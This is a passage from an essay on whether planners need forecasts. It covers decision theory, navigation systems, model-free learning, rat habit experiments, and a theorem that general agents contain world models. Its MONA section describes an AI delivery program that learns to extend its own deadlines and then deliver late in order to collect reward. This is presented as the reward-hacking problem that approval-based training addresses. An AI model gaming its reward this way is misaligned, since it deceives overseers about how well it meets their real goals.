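Both commuters will make the same choice between any two roads. The second commuter obeys Savage's third axiom, because she prefers shorter journeys in both states. His theorem gives a unique set of probabilities only if utilities do not vary in size from state to state, and choices alone cannot show whether they do.

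Baccelli adds that we cannot even tell from someone's choices whether she gives an event no probability or doesn't care what happens if it occurs. If a commuter makes her choices without regard to a possible rail strike, she may be certain that there will be no strike, or she may know that the office closes on strike days. Likewise, if a planner ranks plans without regard to a possible accident, we cannot tell from the rankings alone whether it failed to foresee the accident or foresaw it and gave it no weight.

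Savage's framework is also limited when plans affect the world, because it requires the states to be independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. How long she will live matters to the decision, but she can't treat it as a fixed state, because smoking changes it. Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, avoids this problem by making the probability of each outcome depend on the act, as in the formula for *V*(plan) above. However, preferences are weaker evidence of beliefs in Jeffrey's theory, because two probability functions can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two events is more likely. This makes it harder to infer a planner's forecasts from its choices in many of the cases people worry about, where the plan is meant to change what is likely to happen.

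### What survives the objections

I think the best reply to these objections is to give up the claim about the planner's beliefs and keep the claim about its information. If the bank machine pays thousands of customers with different balances and never lets any of them overdraw, it must have access to the balances or to something that tracks them. This is true even if the machine, unlike a human teller, has no beliefs.

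The same reasoning applies to a planner. Suppose Route A uses a motorway that jams on 20% of days in one city and 40% in another, and the roads are otherwise the same. Route A is then faster on average in the first city, and Route B in the second. A planner that recommends the faster route in both cities must respond to some difference between them. The planner's success supports this conclusion without Savage's axioms. A planner that always recommended Route A would be consistent, but it would be recommending the slower route on average in the second city.

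The reply also deals with part of the problem of varying utilities. When a user tells a navigation program to minimise the mean time, we know how much each minute should count, so a program that has adopted this goal cannot be ranking roads as the second commuter does. But if we are unsure of a trained system's real goal, the ambiguity remains, because we have to infer both the goal and the forecast from the same choices.

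A modest version of the middle claim still holds. A planner that succeeds in varied conditions must have information to distinguish them, but for the two cities, one yes-or-no answer is enough. A list pairing each city with a road, no more detailed than the lodger's note on the fridge, would supply that answer.

### Good by some other standard

So far, we have judged plans only by what they bring about. People also judge plans by features they can check without a forecast. Driving the wrong way down a one-way street is illegal even if the street is empty. A mathematician may prefer the more elegant of two plans for a proof. An official buying hospital equipment may have to advertise the contract and wait a fixed number of days before opening the bids. A plan that skips the wait breaks the procedure even if the best supplier would have won anyway.

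A defender of the formula can accommodate these cases by widening the meaning of "outcome". Savage's theory already requires a wide meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because his outcomes must include everything that affects how good they are. If lemonade is better in hot weather, the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", not just "I drink lemonade". By the same rule, "arrive in 30 minutes after breaking the law" is a different outcome from "arrive in 30 minutes" and can have a lower utility.

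A plan's score can still be written as a probability when it depends only on whether the plan follows known rules, but little forecasting is left. For example, the probability that a route obeys the one-way signs is either 1 or 0. A program can find out which by comparing the route with a map of the signs, without any information about what will happen on the road. Calling this comparison a forecast made with 100% certainty would make every property of a plan a forecast, including its length in words.

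Many rules exist because someone once made a forecast. Town planners presumably made the street one-way because they expected collisions. The program can apply that rule without repeating the forecast. Its plans will then be legal, but they will be safe only as long as the rule suits the traffic.

Many real scores combine checking a plan against rules with predicting its outcome. For example, a route finder can discard illegal routes and then rank the rest by predicted travel time. So whether scoring involves forecasting depends on which part of the score we mean.

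### Forecasts need candidates

The identity also fails in the other direction, because a machine can forecast outcomes perfectly and still be useless as a planner. As the Rubik's Cube example showed, finding a good plan can be hard even when every move is exactly predictable. A driver crossing a grid of streets ten blocks wide and ten blocks deep has 184,756 routes to choose from, even if she never turns away from her destination. A perfect forecaster could tell her how long any route would take, but someone would have to name the route first. If nobody thought of the fastest one, she could only use the forecasts to choose the best of the routes that had been named.

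Developers of navigation services treat proposing a route and predicting its travel time as separate jobs. *DuETA* (2022) describes a system that predicts travel times for Baidu Maps, a Chinese navigation service. The service first produces several candidate routes from its map of the road network. The predictor then receives a route and a departure time and estimates how long the journey will take, but it cannot propose other roads.

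### What Google Maps predicts

Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, has a similar division. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that Google uses to predict the expected travel time for a candidate route, given current traffic. The route comes from a "prior system".

The model works with short pieces of road, on average 50 to 100 metres long. The developers join about 20 of these into a longer stretch that follows a typical traffic route. For each stretch, the model predicts the crossing time for a driver who enters it now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. A program then works along the route in order. If the driver should reach the second stretch in five minutes, the program interpolates between that stretch's predictions for now and for ten minutes ahead. If those are two minutes and three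 minutes, it uses two and a half. The driver should then reach the third stretch after seven and a half minutes, and the program repeats the calculation for each remaining stretch.

This is an explicit forecast, and it has to account for future traffic because a road that is clear now may be full when the driver gets there. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues trained the model on the times that vehicles actually took. Its inputs include speeds from the previous 34 minutes and averages for the same time of day and day of the week over the past 17 weeks. In cities such as Sydney, the new model produced over 40% fewer estimates with errors above a set threshold than the system it replaced.

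The forecast is also narrow. The model uses past traffic speeds but doesn't directly predict future ones. It can predict the time for each short piece of road, but the service uses a single prediction for the whole stretch, because adding up the small predictions can also add up their errors and make the total less accurate. The forecast gives only one expected time, which is not enough for a commuter with a train to catch, and it doesn't include the noise outside the hospital.

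Google has also studied what makes a route good apart from its predicted time. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) presents a method that learns people's route preferences from records of their trips. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the preferences that would explain people's behaviour, much as Savage inferred utilities from choices. The resulting policy improved route quality by 16–24% globally.

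A score of this kind can draw on forecasts that the program never makes. If local drivers avoid a road because it floods after rain, the program can learn from their recorded detours to rank that road lower, without any data about rain or floods. But it may keep avoiding the road for some time after the council has fixed the drains.

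## Can good plans be made without forecasting at the time of planning?

A planner can make good plans without forecasting at the time if the forecasting was done earlier or by someone else. It can reuse a stored plan, imitate an expert, look up a value it learned by trial and error, or choose whatever an overseer would approve. For example, a route finder can learn to avoid a flooded road from the detours of drivers who predicted the problem or remembered getting stuck there. Each of these methods fails when the borrowed information no longer fits the situation.

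### Reusing a stored plan

The note on the lodger's fridge is the simplest stored plan. Programmers use a more flexible kind in hierarchical task networks (HTNs). An HTN planner breaks a large task into smaller ones until it has only actions that a machine can carry out directly. In an example from *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), the task "make soup" becomes "pick up the onion", "chop the onion" and "cook". The planner gets this breakdown from a method, a stored recipe for one task. Each method has preconditions, such as an onion being in the kitchen, and a task may have several methods. If the planner takes the first method whose preconditions hold, it can produce a complete plan without scoring any plan.

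According to *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019), HTN methods encode "standard operating procedures". Whoever writes them therefore does most of the forecasting. The cook who wrote the soup recipe expected the onion to soften in the pot, but the planner can follow the recipe without expecting this. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) lists the time needed to write methods as a drawback of HTN planning, and notes that researchers have developed ways to learn them from data.

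HTN planners still make some predictions. As in Nau's framework, the description of each basic action includes how it changes the world. The planner may need to predict that the onion will be in the cook's hand before it can add the chopping step. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) explains that the planner may also try several methods to find the best one. It then needs some way to compare them. But it predicts only the conditions that its programmers wrote into the actions and methods. If they left out the smoke alarm, the planner can't predict that frying the onion will set it off.

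Case-based planning stores whole plans from the past and adapts them. Kristian Hammond's program CHEF created new Szechwan recipes by retrieving an old recipe that met similar goals and changing parts of it. If it has a recipe for beef with green beans and the user wants beef with broccoli, it can swap the vegetables without simulating what happens in the pan. The swap may go wrong, for example if water from the beef makes the broccoli soggy.

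CHEF, the best-known planner built on memory, stored its failures as well as its successes, and filed each failure under the features of the situation that predicted it. After one dish came out with soggy broccoli, it could retrieve a warning whenever a user wanted a crisp vegetable fried with watery meat. Hammond (1986), in *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures*, argued that a planner needs to predict failures to avoid them. CHEF did forecast, but only problems it had encountered before. It learned to predict them by analysing what had caused each failure, and at planning time it only had to recognise the warning signs.

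### Imitating an expert

An imitator learns from records of what experts did. Each record pairs a situation *s*ᵢ with the action *a*ᵢ that the expert took in it. Training adjusts the policy π to make the experts' actions as probable as possible, usually by maximising

Σ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)

over all the records. Nothing in this sum represents an outcome. If experienced commuters take route A on most days and route B when the radio reports a jam, the policy will come to do the same, though its training data include no journey times.

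The experts the program imitates did the forecasting, or learned from mornings when their own plans went badly. Whoever chose the experts may also have used information about outcomes, for example by keeping only the records of drivers who arrived on time.

Imitation fails if the experts respond to something that the records leave out. Suppose an expert takes A unless the traffic report mentions a jam, which gives her a mean time of 32 minutes. If the imitator's records omit the report, they show only that she takes A four times out of five. An imitator that copies this proportion at random loses the forecast that made her choices good, and its mean time is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 40 = 36.8 minutes, which is worse than the 36 minutes it would get by always taking A.

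Records of good drivers also contain few skids, so an imitator that skids has little to copy. A planner that could predict the effect of turning the wheel might work out what to do.

### Looking up a learned value

Q-learning is a standard form of model-free learning. The learner stores a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After every action, it updates the number:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *d* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

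Here *r* is the reward the learner has just received, *s*′ is the situation it has reached, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest number it has stored for any action there. The discount *d*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The bracket contains a new estimate of the total reward minus the old one, and the learning rate *α* sets how far the stored number moves towards the new estimate.

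Suppose the commuter's reward is minus the length of her journey in minutes, and she learns at a rate of 0.1. We treat the whole journey as one action, so there is no later reward to add. Her number for A is −36. Today A is jammed and takes 60 minutes, so the new number is −36 + 0.1 × (−60 + 36) = −38.4. Over many days, clear journeys raise the number and jams lower it, so it stays around −36. The number for B stays at −40. She usually chooses A because its number is higher.

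The update uses the next situation *s*′ but doesn't record which action led to it. Once the commuter has learned her numbers, she can't work out from −36 where she will be at 8:15, how often A jams or whether her car disturbs the hospital patients. If the reward also counts each pound in tolls as two minutes, she can't even recover the journey time, because a free 36-minute road and a 30-minute road with a £3 toll both get −36.

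Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this "caching". They describe a cached value as a summary of long-run future value that is separate from the outcomes themselves. They also call it a prediction, which seems right. Anyone could read out −36 before the commuter chooses, so by the earlier definition it is an explicit forecast, but only of her total reward. She learned it from past trials, by actually sitting in traffic in the mornings.

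Some model-free methods adjust the policy directly, without needing even this number. But "model-free" describes only how a system learns, so a large network trained this way might still develop some form of look-ahead internally.

### Choosing what an overseer would approve

A planner can also score a plan by how an overseer would rate it. *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", describes a way to train such a system. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so the agent may learn a series of steps that earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. For example, a delivery program rewarded for every parcel that arrives before its deadline might learn to extend the deadlines and then deliver late. Ordinary training reinforces the extensions because it gives them credit for the rewards that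 follow.

*MONA* removes that credit. The program learns to pick the action with the highest immediate reward,

π(*s*) = the action *a* that maximises *r*(*s*, *a*),

and the reward reflects how good the action looks to an overseer who considers its future effects. If she sees no good reason to extend the deadlines, that step gets a low rating, and the punctual deliveries afterwards don't raise it. She can still give a high rating to a step that pays off later, such as loading the van the night before.

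The overseer does the forecasting, and the program only has to predict her approval. If she hasn't heard that a bridge is closed, she will approve a route across it, and a program that predicts her perfectly will recommend that route. The program won't learn about the closure from slow journeys either, because *MONA* keeps real-world results out of the reward, where they could reintroduce the original problem. *MONA* also acknowledges that very long or high-impact steps are hard to evaluate, and an overseer's forecast is most likely to be wrong for those steps.

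### A test with spoiled food

On an ordinary morning, a commuter who forecasts journey times and one who looks up stored values both take route A. We have to change the situation to tell them apart, and psychologists worked out how to do this with rats.

Adams and Dickinson reported an early experiment in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. The question was whether the rats would still work for food they no longer wanted. Daw and colleagues describe the usual form of the experiment:

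1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, where it finds a pellet.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness.
3. The rat gets access to the lever again, but pressing it delivers no food.

The third step withholds food so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now produces something bad. To press less, it has to combine two things it already knows, that the lever produces this food and that the food is now unpleasant. A rat that relies on a stored value for pressing will keep pressing, because its bad experience with the food hasn't changed that value.

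Whether rats respond to a drop in the food's value depends on their training. After moderate training, they press a lever less for spoiled food. After extensive training with one lever and one food, they press about as much as rats whose food is still good. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering this effect of extra training and cites a long series of replications. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training also pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on a different one, so a general loss of appetite couldn't explain the result.

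Practice alone doesn't determine whether an animal forecasts outcomes when it acts. Daw and colleagues report that rats with two actions leading to two different foods remain sensitive to whether a food has been spoiled, even after extensive training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressed less for alcohol if they had already had some, even after at least 100 training sessions. Individual rats also changed in different directions as training went on.

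An animal can use habit for one step of a plan and knowledge of the outcome for another in the same test. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* studied rats given amphetamine before training, which makes habits form faster. After experimenters paired the food with illness, the rats kept pressing the lever but went to the food magazine less often. What they had learned about the food affected only the second step, going to collect it. When pressing delivered that food again, untreated rats pressed less, while rats given a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor kept pressing at the normal rate.

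Brain damage can also disrupt one method and leave the other working. Daw and colleagues cite studies in which damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stopped the habit from taking over, so that even overtrained rats responded to the change in the food. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, even moderately trained rats kept pressing despite the change.

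Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever method is more certain about the value of an action. A forecaster is more accurate early in training, because one new experience of a situation can change its estimate for every action that leads to that situation. Stored values take longer to learn but are quick to look up, and they avoid the error that each additional step adds to a forecast. In their simulations, pressing the lever, which was two steps from the food, became a habit with practice, while entering the magazine, which was one step away, did not. When the simulated rats had a lever to press, a chain to pull and two foods to earn, they had less experience with each, so the stored values never became reliable enough to replace the forecasts. The simulations reproduce the main pattern of the results, but Daw and colleagues did not try to match the exact rates of pressing.

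### The road closure

For the commuter, the equivalent of spoiled food would be a day when the office is shut. A commuter who forecasts stays at home, while one who acts on a stored value sets off as usual. If the road is closed instead, she still wants to get to the office, but route A is no longer a quick way there. Drummond and Niv (2024) distinguish these two kinds of change and explain that an animal that has learned what its action leads to should respond to both.

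Suppose the radio announces that the motorway on route A will be closed for a month, and the detour makes every journey on A take 60 minutes. A commuter with a world model changes the time for A, compares 60 minutes with 40, and takes B that morning. A commuter who relies only on stored values still has −36 for A and −40 for B, and can't use the announcement to update them. She takes A that morning and the next, and her value for A falls to −38.4 and then to −40.56. On the third morning she takes B, having lost 40 minutes over the two days.

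She takes longer to switch to B if she learns the route in stages. Suppose the first stage of A takes 15 minutes to a bridge, and the rest has a mean of 21 minutes. The closure is beyond the bridge and makes the second stage take 45 minutes. Her first slow journey changes only the value stored for the second stage, because she had already updated the value for leaving home when she reached the bridge, using the old value of −21 for the rest. Later slow journeys lower the value for leaving home gradually, and with the same learning rate she needs eight slow journeys before she takes B. Daw and colleagues identify this delay as a general drawback of using one stored value to update another.

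The world-model commuter returns to A as soon as she hears that the motorway has reopened. The other commuter may never return, because her number for A can't improve until she takes A again. To avoid this problem, Q-learning programs usually try actions at random from time to time.

The other planners switch when their sources of information change:

| Planner | What has to change | When it switches to route B |
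|---|---|---|
| Commuter with a world model | Her estimate of the time on A | The same morning, if she hears the news |
| Commuter with stored values | Her number for A | After two to eight bad journeys in these examples |
| Lodger with a note | The note | When someone rewrites it |
| Imitator | Its records of experts | After training on records made since the closure |
| Program that predicts approval | The overseer's ratings | After training on ratings from an overseer who knows of the closure |

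An immediate switch is good evidence of forecasting only if the planner has not already learned how to respond to that change. A commuter who has been through ten announced closures may have a stored value, perhaps −60, for the situation "the radio says A is closed", and would then take B at once without working anything out. Conversely, a forecaster can fail the test, for instance if her world model includes traffic but not closures.

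The commuter with stored values does have the advantage that looking up a number is easy. Kool and colleagues (2018) point out that planning with a model lets a person change course without relearning everything, but takes more time and computing effort. If A closes for a month once in ten years, not having to think about the roads every morning may be worth losing 40 minutes.

### Robots that look instead of predicting

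The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted machines to depend less on internal models of the world. His paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes robots built from many simple parts that work in parallel. Each part connects sensing directly to action and communicates relatively little with the others. These robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. If someone leaves a chair in the way, such a robot can sense it and turn without having predicted that it would be there.

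These robots are strong evidence that good behaviour doesn't require a detailed forecast, at least when mistakes are small and the robot can correct them quickly. But they don't show that anyone can write a good plan without forecasting, because the robots don't have to produce a plan in advance. A tool that gives its user a complete set of directions can't check for obstacles halfway through. Brooks's engineers also built the robots up gradually and presumably discarded arrangements that crashed into things, so some of the foresight came from earlier failures.

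Brooks's position was less extreme than his title suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his complaint that people often criticised his paper for advocating no representation at all. In another article, Brooks reported that robots in this tradition had used expectations, plans and goals without a central symbolic description of the world. He objected to the single detailed model that older AI systems consulted before every action, and a robot can make small predictions without one.

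### Fire commanders

Experienced people often act quickly without comparing plans. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers about 32 difficult incidents. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience. The interviewers identified 156 points at which the officer could have chosen differently, and found signs that the officer had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of them. At more than 80%, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually worked. Most decisions took less than a minute.

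Officers relied less on recognition when the situation was unfamiliar. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with.

| | Decision points | Recognised a familiar situation | Compared options or invented new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping station | 22 | 10 (45%) | 12 (55%) |
| All other incidents | 134 | 117 (87%) | 17 (13%) |

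The comparison is imperfect because the officers at the pumping station also had more time and made many decisions in groups. But it fits the idea that recognition works best in familiar situations.

Recognition only partly replaced forecasting. The officers simply acted when a situation closely matched a familiar type, but when they had doubts, they often imagined carrying out the plan and looked for problems. One officer found an unconscious driver trapped in a crashed car. The usual procedure was to cut the car open with a hydraulic tool, but he noticed that the roof supports had already broken. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, went through the plan at least once more, and then had his crew do it. The rescue succeeded. He had forecast the outcome of one plan without ranking it against others.

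Another officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from a sign support on a highway overpass. He considered a standard harness but rejected it, because turning her to put it on would have endangered her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, and in less than a minute he had settled on the belt that firefighters use to attach themselves to ladders. But ladder belts are designed to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer had foreseen how his crew would attach the belt, but not that she could slip out of it. He realised afterwards that they could have secured her with a rope.

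Even the officers who acted at once had expectations. In one case, a crew sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of a house fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. Their leader had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He had not predicted the collapse, but he expected an ordinary house fire to respond to water in a certain way, and when this one didn't, he abandoned a plan designed for ordinary fires.

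Klein and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the officers' decisions were correct, and they found some errors of judgment. They also relied on memories of events, some of which had happened more than five years earlier. The study is therefore better evidence of how experts choose plans than of how good those plans are.

### Conditions for planning without a forecast

A planner can rely on recognition if it or its teachers have dealt with similar situations before and it can tell when a new one is different. The officer in the burning house, for example, would have had no reason to leave if he had known only what to do at a house fire and not how the fire should respond to water.

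The world must also stay stable long enough for old lessons to be useful. In the staged example, the commuter needed eight slow journeys to respond to a closure. If a different road closed every week, she would commute on only five days before the closure changed, and her stored values would always be out of date. A planner that can read closure notices and recalculate wouldn't have this problem.

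Stored values also depend on a fixed goal. The commuter can't use −36 to work out how to catch a train, so she would have to learn a separate set of numbers for that goal, and another for avoiding tolls. With ten roads and ten goals she would need 100 numbers, whereas a single model of the ten roads could serve every goal that depends on what happens on them. Whether a planner that handles many goals must therefore contain a world model is a mathematical question, which doesn't arise when the goal is fixed.

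Learning from failures also requires that the failures be tolerable. A commuter can lose 40 minutes and a cook can throw away soggy broccoli, but nobody can learn how to evacuate a particular city by trying a hundred bad evacuations. When people will carry out a plan only once, in conditions nobody has met before, the planner may have no stored plan that fits, no expert to copy and no past trials to learn from. An overseer could still judge the plan, but she would have to forecast its effects to judge it well.

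## Must a planner that handles many goals contain a world model?

A commuter who relies on stored values needs a separate number for every road and goal, so her table contains more information about the roads as she adds goals. With enough goals, someone could presumably rebuild a model of the roads from the table. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. If a planner does well enough on a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query it can work out roughly how likely each action is to lead to each next state. This holds however its developers built or trained it.

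### Measuring a forecast from outside

The method compares an uncertain journey with journeys of known length to infer the probability a planner acts on. As before, a planner that minimises the mean time and ranks route A between fixed journeys of 35 and 40 minutes acts as if *p*, the chance of a jam, lies between 1/6 and 1/3. Varying the time on route B would let us narrow this range. A planner that picks A when B takes 36.3 minutes, but picks B when it takes 35.7, acts as if *p* lies between 19% and 21%.

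This method uses the known time of B as a yardstick, so it requires an outcome that both we and the planner already know for certain, and a way to change it. Richens and colleagues assume neither. In their theorem, the world stays the same and the questioner changes the goal, using repeated trials instead of a known outcome as the yardstick. The questioner finds out how likely a jam is by asking the planner to choose between goals such as "at most ten jams in fifty drives" and "more than ten".

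### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues describe a world with finitely many states and actions. For every state *s*, action *a* and next state *s*′, there is a fixed probability *P* that taking *a* in *s* leads to *s*′. A world model in the narrow sense has to predict these probabilities. The planner always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

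A simple goal specifies a set of states or actions and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as "collect the parcel, then reach the office", whose depth *n* is the number of stages. A goal can also offer alternatives, and its depth is then that of the longest one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair will fail with the chance that it won't find an engineer.

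The planner is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate *δ* measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a planner with *δ* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. Unlike Savage's axioms, which require only consistency, this standard requires success in the actual world. The theorem can therefore be used to recover the true probabilities, not just the ones the planner seems to believe.

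Now suppose the planner's failure rate is at most *δ* on every goal of depth *n* or less, where *n* is greater than 1. Then its choices determine an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability *P*, and the error is at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

### The proof by either-or goals

To measure the chance of a jam on route A, the questioner sets a goal with two alternatives:

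1. Take A today, and then meet at most *k* jams in the next 50 drives on A.
2. Take B today, and then meet more than *k* jams in the next 50 drives on A.

Today's drive only shows which alternative the planner is pursuing, and it doesn't count towards the 50. The planner has to commit before it sees any of those 50 drives, so it can't use feedback from them to choose.

No policy can make the road jam more or less often. All a planner can do after today is keep returning home and taking A, so its chance of success depends only on *p* and on the alternative it chose. The number of jams, *X*, follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. If A jams on 20% of days, the chances near the middle are:

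| *k* | At most *k* jams in 50 drives | More than *k* jams | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 69% | B |
| 9 | 44% | 56% | B |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | A |
| 11 | 71% | 29% | A |

The questioner raises *k* from 0 and watches for the planner to switch from B to A. A perfect planner switches at *k* = 10, and 10/50 correctly gives the share of days on which A jams, 20%. If A jammed on 40% of days, the planner would switch at *k* = 20.

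An imperfect planner may switch a little early or late. With *δ* = 0.3, it can choose the worse alternative if that alternative's chance of success is at least 70% of the better one's. At *k* = 8 or *k* = 12, the two chances are too far apart for it to choose wrongly. It could therefore switch at 9, 10 or 11, which would give an estimate between 18% and 22%.

Each drive adds two stages to the goal, first getting home and taking A, then meeting or not meeting a jam. Today's choice adds one more, so 50 drives make a goal of depth 101. In general, *N* trials need a depth of *n* = 2*N* + 1. Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number falls far from its mean, to show that the estimate from *N* trials is wrong by at most √[*P*(1 − *P*) / (*N*(1 − *δ*))]. Replacing *N* with (*n* − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem. The questioner can repeat the procedure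 for every state, action and next state to build the whole model.

### How much the bound guarantees

For a planner that never falls short of the best policy (*δ* = 0) on goals up to depth 101, the bound works out as follows:

| True probability *P* | Largest possible error | Error as a share of *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 28% |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 447% |

For common events, the bound is larger than the actual error. A perfect planner's switching point lies within one jam of 50*P*, so the error is at most 1/50, or 0.02.

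For rare events, even a small error can matter. An error of 0.0045 is more than four times a probability of 0.001, so the planner may treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible without breaking the guarantee. If that event is an accident on A, there is a 95% chance of no accident in 50 drives, so the planner should choose "at most *k* accidents" for every *k*, starting from 0. A planner that thought accidents were impossible would make the same choices. With 50 trials, the questioner can't tell the probability from zero for any event rarer than about 1.4%. Distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand accident from an impossible one would take 693 trials, which means goals of depth 1,387.

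This limits what the theorem guarantees, but the planner may still know the accident rate exactly, and other goals might reveal that it does. If A jams on 20% of days, the chance of four jams in a row is 0.16% and the chance of five is 0.032%. Suppose a planner would rather bet on four jams in a row than on an accident on the next drive, but would rather bet on the accident than on five jams in a row. It must then put the chance of an accident between those two figures. A planner that was perfect on every goal of depth 101 would get these bets right. But the proof requires only a small set of goals about repeated trials. A planner that is good at just those may know nothing about the accident, and that ignorance can do harm even when it hardly affects the average result.

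The guarantee weakens but still holds when the planner fails often. A planner with *δ* = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. This raises the bound for *P* = 0.5 from 0.07 to 0.22 at depth 101, but the bound falls back to 0.07 at depth 1,001. As long as *δ* is below 1, the questioner can make the estimate as accurate as they like by setting deeper goals, provided that the planner maintains its success rate on them.

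Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free method can avoid learning how the world behaves. If nobody can learn an accurate model of some part of the world, no planner can guarantee good results there on a wide range of goals that take many steps. A planner there would have to learn as it went along, only as fast as the world responded. Brooks's office robots had only a few things to do and could correct their mistakes, so they don't contradict this.

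### Planners judged only on the next step

The theorem requires a depth greater than 1, and Richens and colleagues show why in a second theorem. They consider a planner that is perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step" but may be bad at longer goals, and they prove that its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

To be perfect at such goals, the planner only needs to know which action is best for each set of next states. If it takes road A when the goal is "avoid a jam on this drive", then A is no more likely to jam than road B. But if the roads jam equally often, either choice is perfect, whether they jam on 1% of days or 99%. The same is true for every state and every goal of this kind, so the planner's choices are compatible with any value of *P* from 0 to 1.

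Such a planner still has some information, because it must pick the better action wherever the actions differ. This information ranks the actions without giving their values, like a list of mountains in order of height that leaves out the heights. Goals with several stages make it possible to work out the values, because the questioner can compare an event with repetitions of itself.

### An experiment in a small world

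Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial world with 20 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities. Each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. Each agent learned a world model from these steps and used it to choose actions. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices, not to their world models.

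| Steps of experience | Mean error, goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The recovered models became more accurate as the agents gained experience, but increasing goal depth beyond 50 made little difference. Much of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. There were 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent with 10,000 steps had tried each about 100 times on average. Estimating a 20% chance from 100 trials typically gives an error of about 3 percentage points.

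Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for its use on real systems, which are rarely reliable at everything. But these agents had world models by design, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract an existing model. It doesn't show how well the procedure would work on a system that had learned without one.

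### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem applies to planners that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions.

If a planner chooses at random, its choices could conceal some of the information it contains, or it could need less information. If it tosses a coin between the two alternatives for every *k*, it succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices give no information about the road. Cifuentes therefore requires *δ* to be below 1/2. The questioner now looks for the *k* at which the planner begins to choose A more often than B. This gives a weaker guarantee than before. With 50 trials, *δ* = 0 and *P* = 0.5, the bound rises from 0.07 to 0.11.

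Even a planner that can't tell any states apart must know the transition probabilities to do well on the goals in the proof. It can complete the 50 trials by moving at random, since it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action, perhaps without noticing. It needs the probabilities only for its first choice, between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*".

Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state of the world. If the goals concern only what the planner can observe, it needs no information about differences it can't observe. A navigation program without a microphone could perfectly achieve every goal about its sensor readings without any information about whether the car wakes the patients in the hospital. Cifuentes also suspects that the result could fail to hold if the planner had to achieve its goals quickly, because wandering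 at random would no longer be a good strategy.

The 2026 paper also shows that simpler questions are enough. The original proof uses goals with many alternatives, because ten jams can fall among 50 drives in about ten billion orders. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as "a jam on the next drive" and "no jam on the next seven drives". If A jams on 20% of days, the chances of these are 20% and 21%, so a perfect planner picks the seven clear drives. If the second alternative is eight clear drives, its chance falls to 17%, and the planner picks the jam. From these two choices, the questioner can work out that *p* is between 18.8% and 20.3%.

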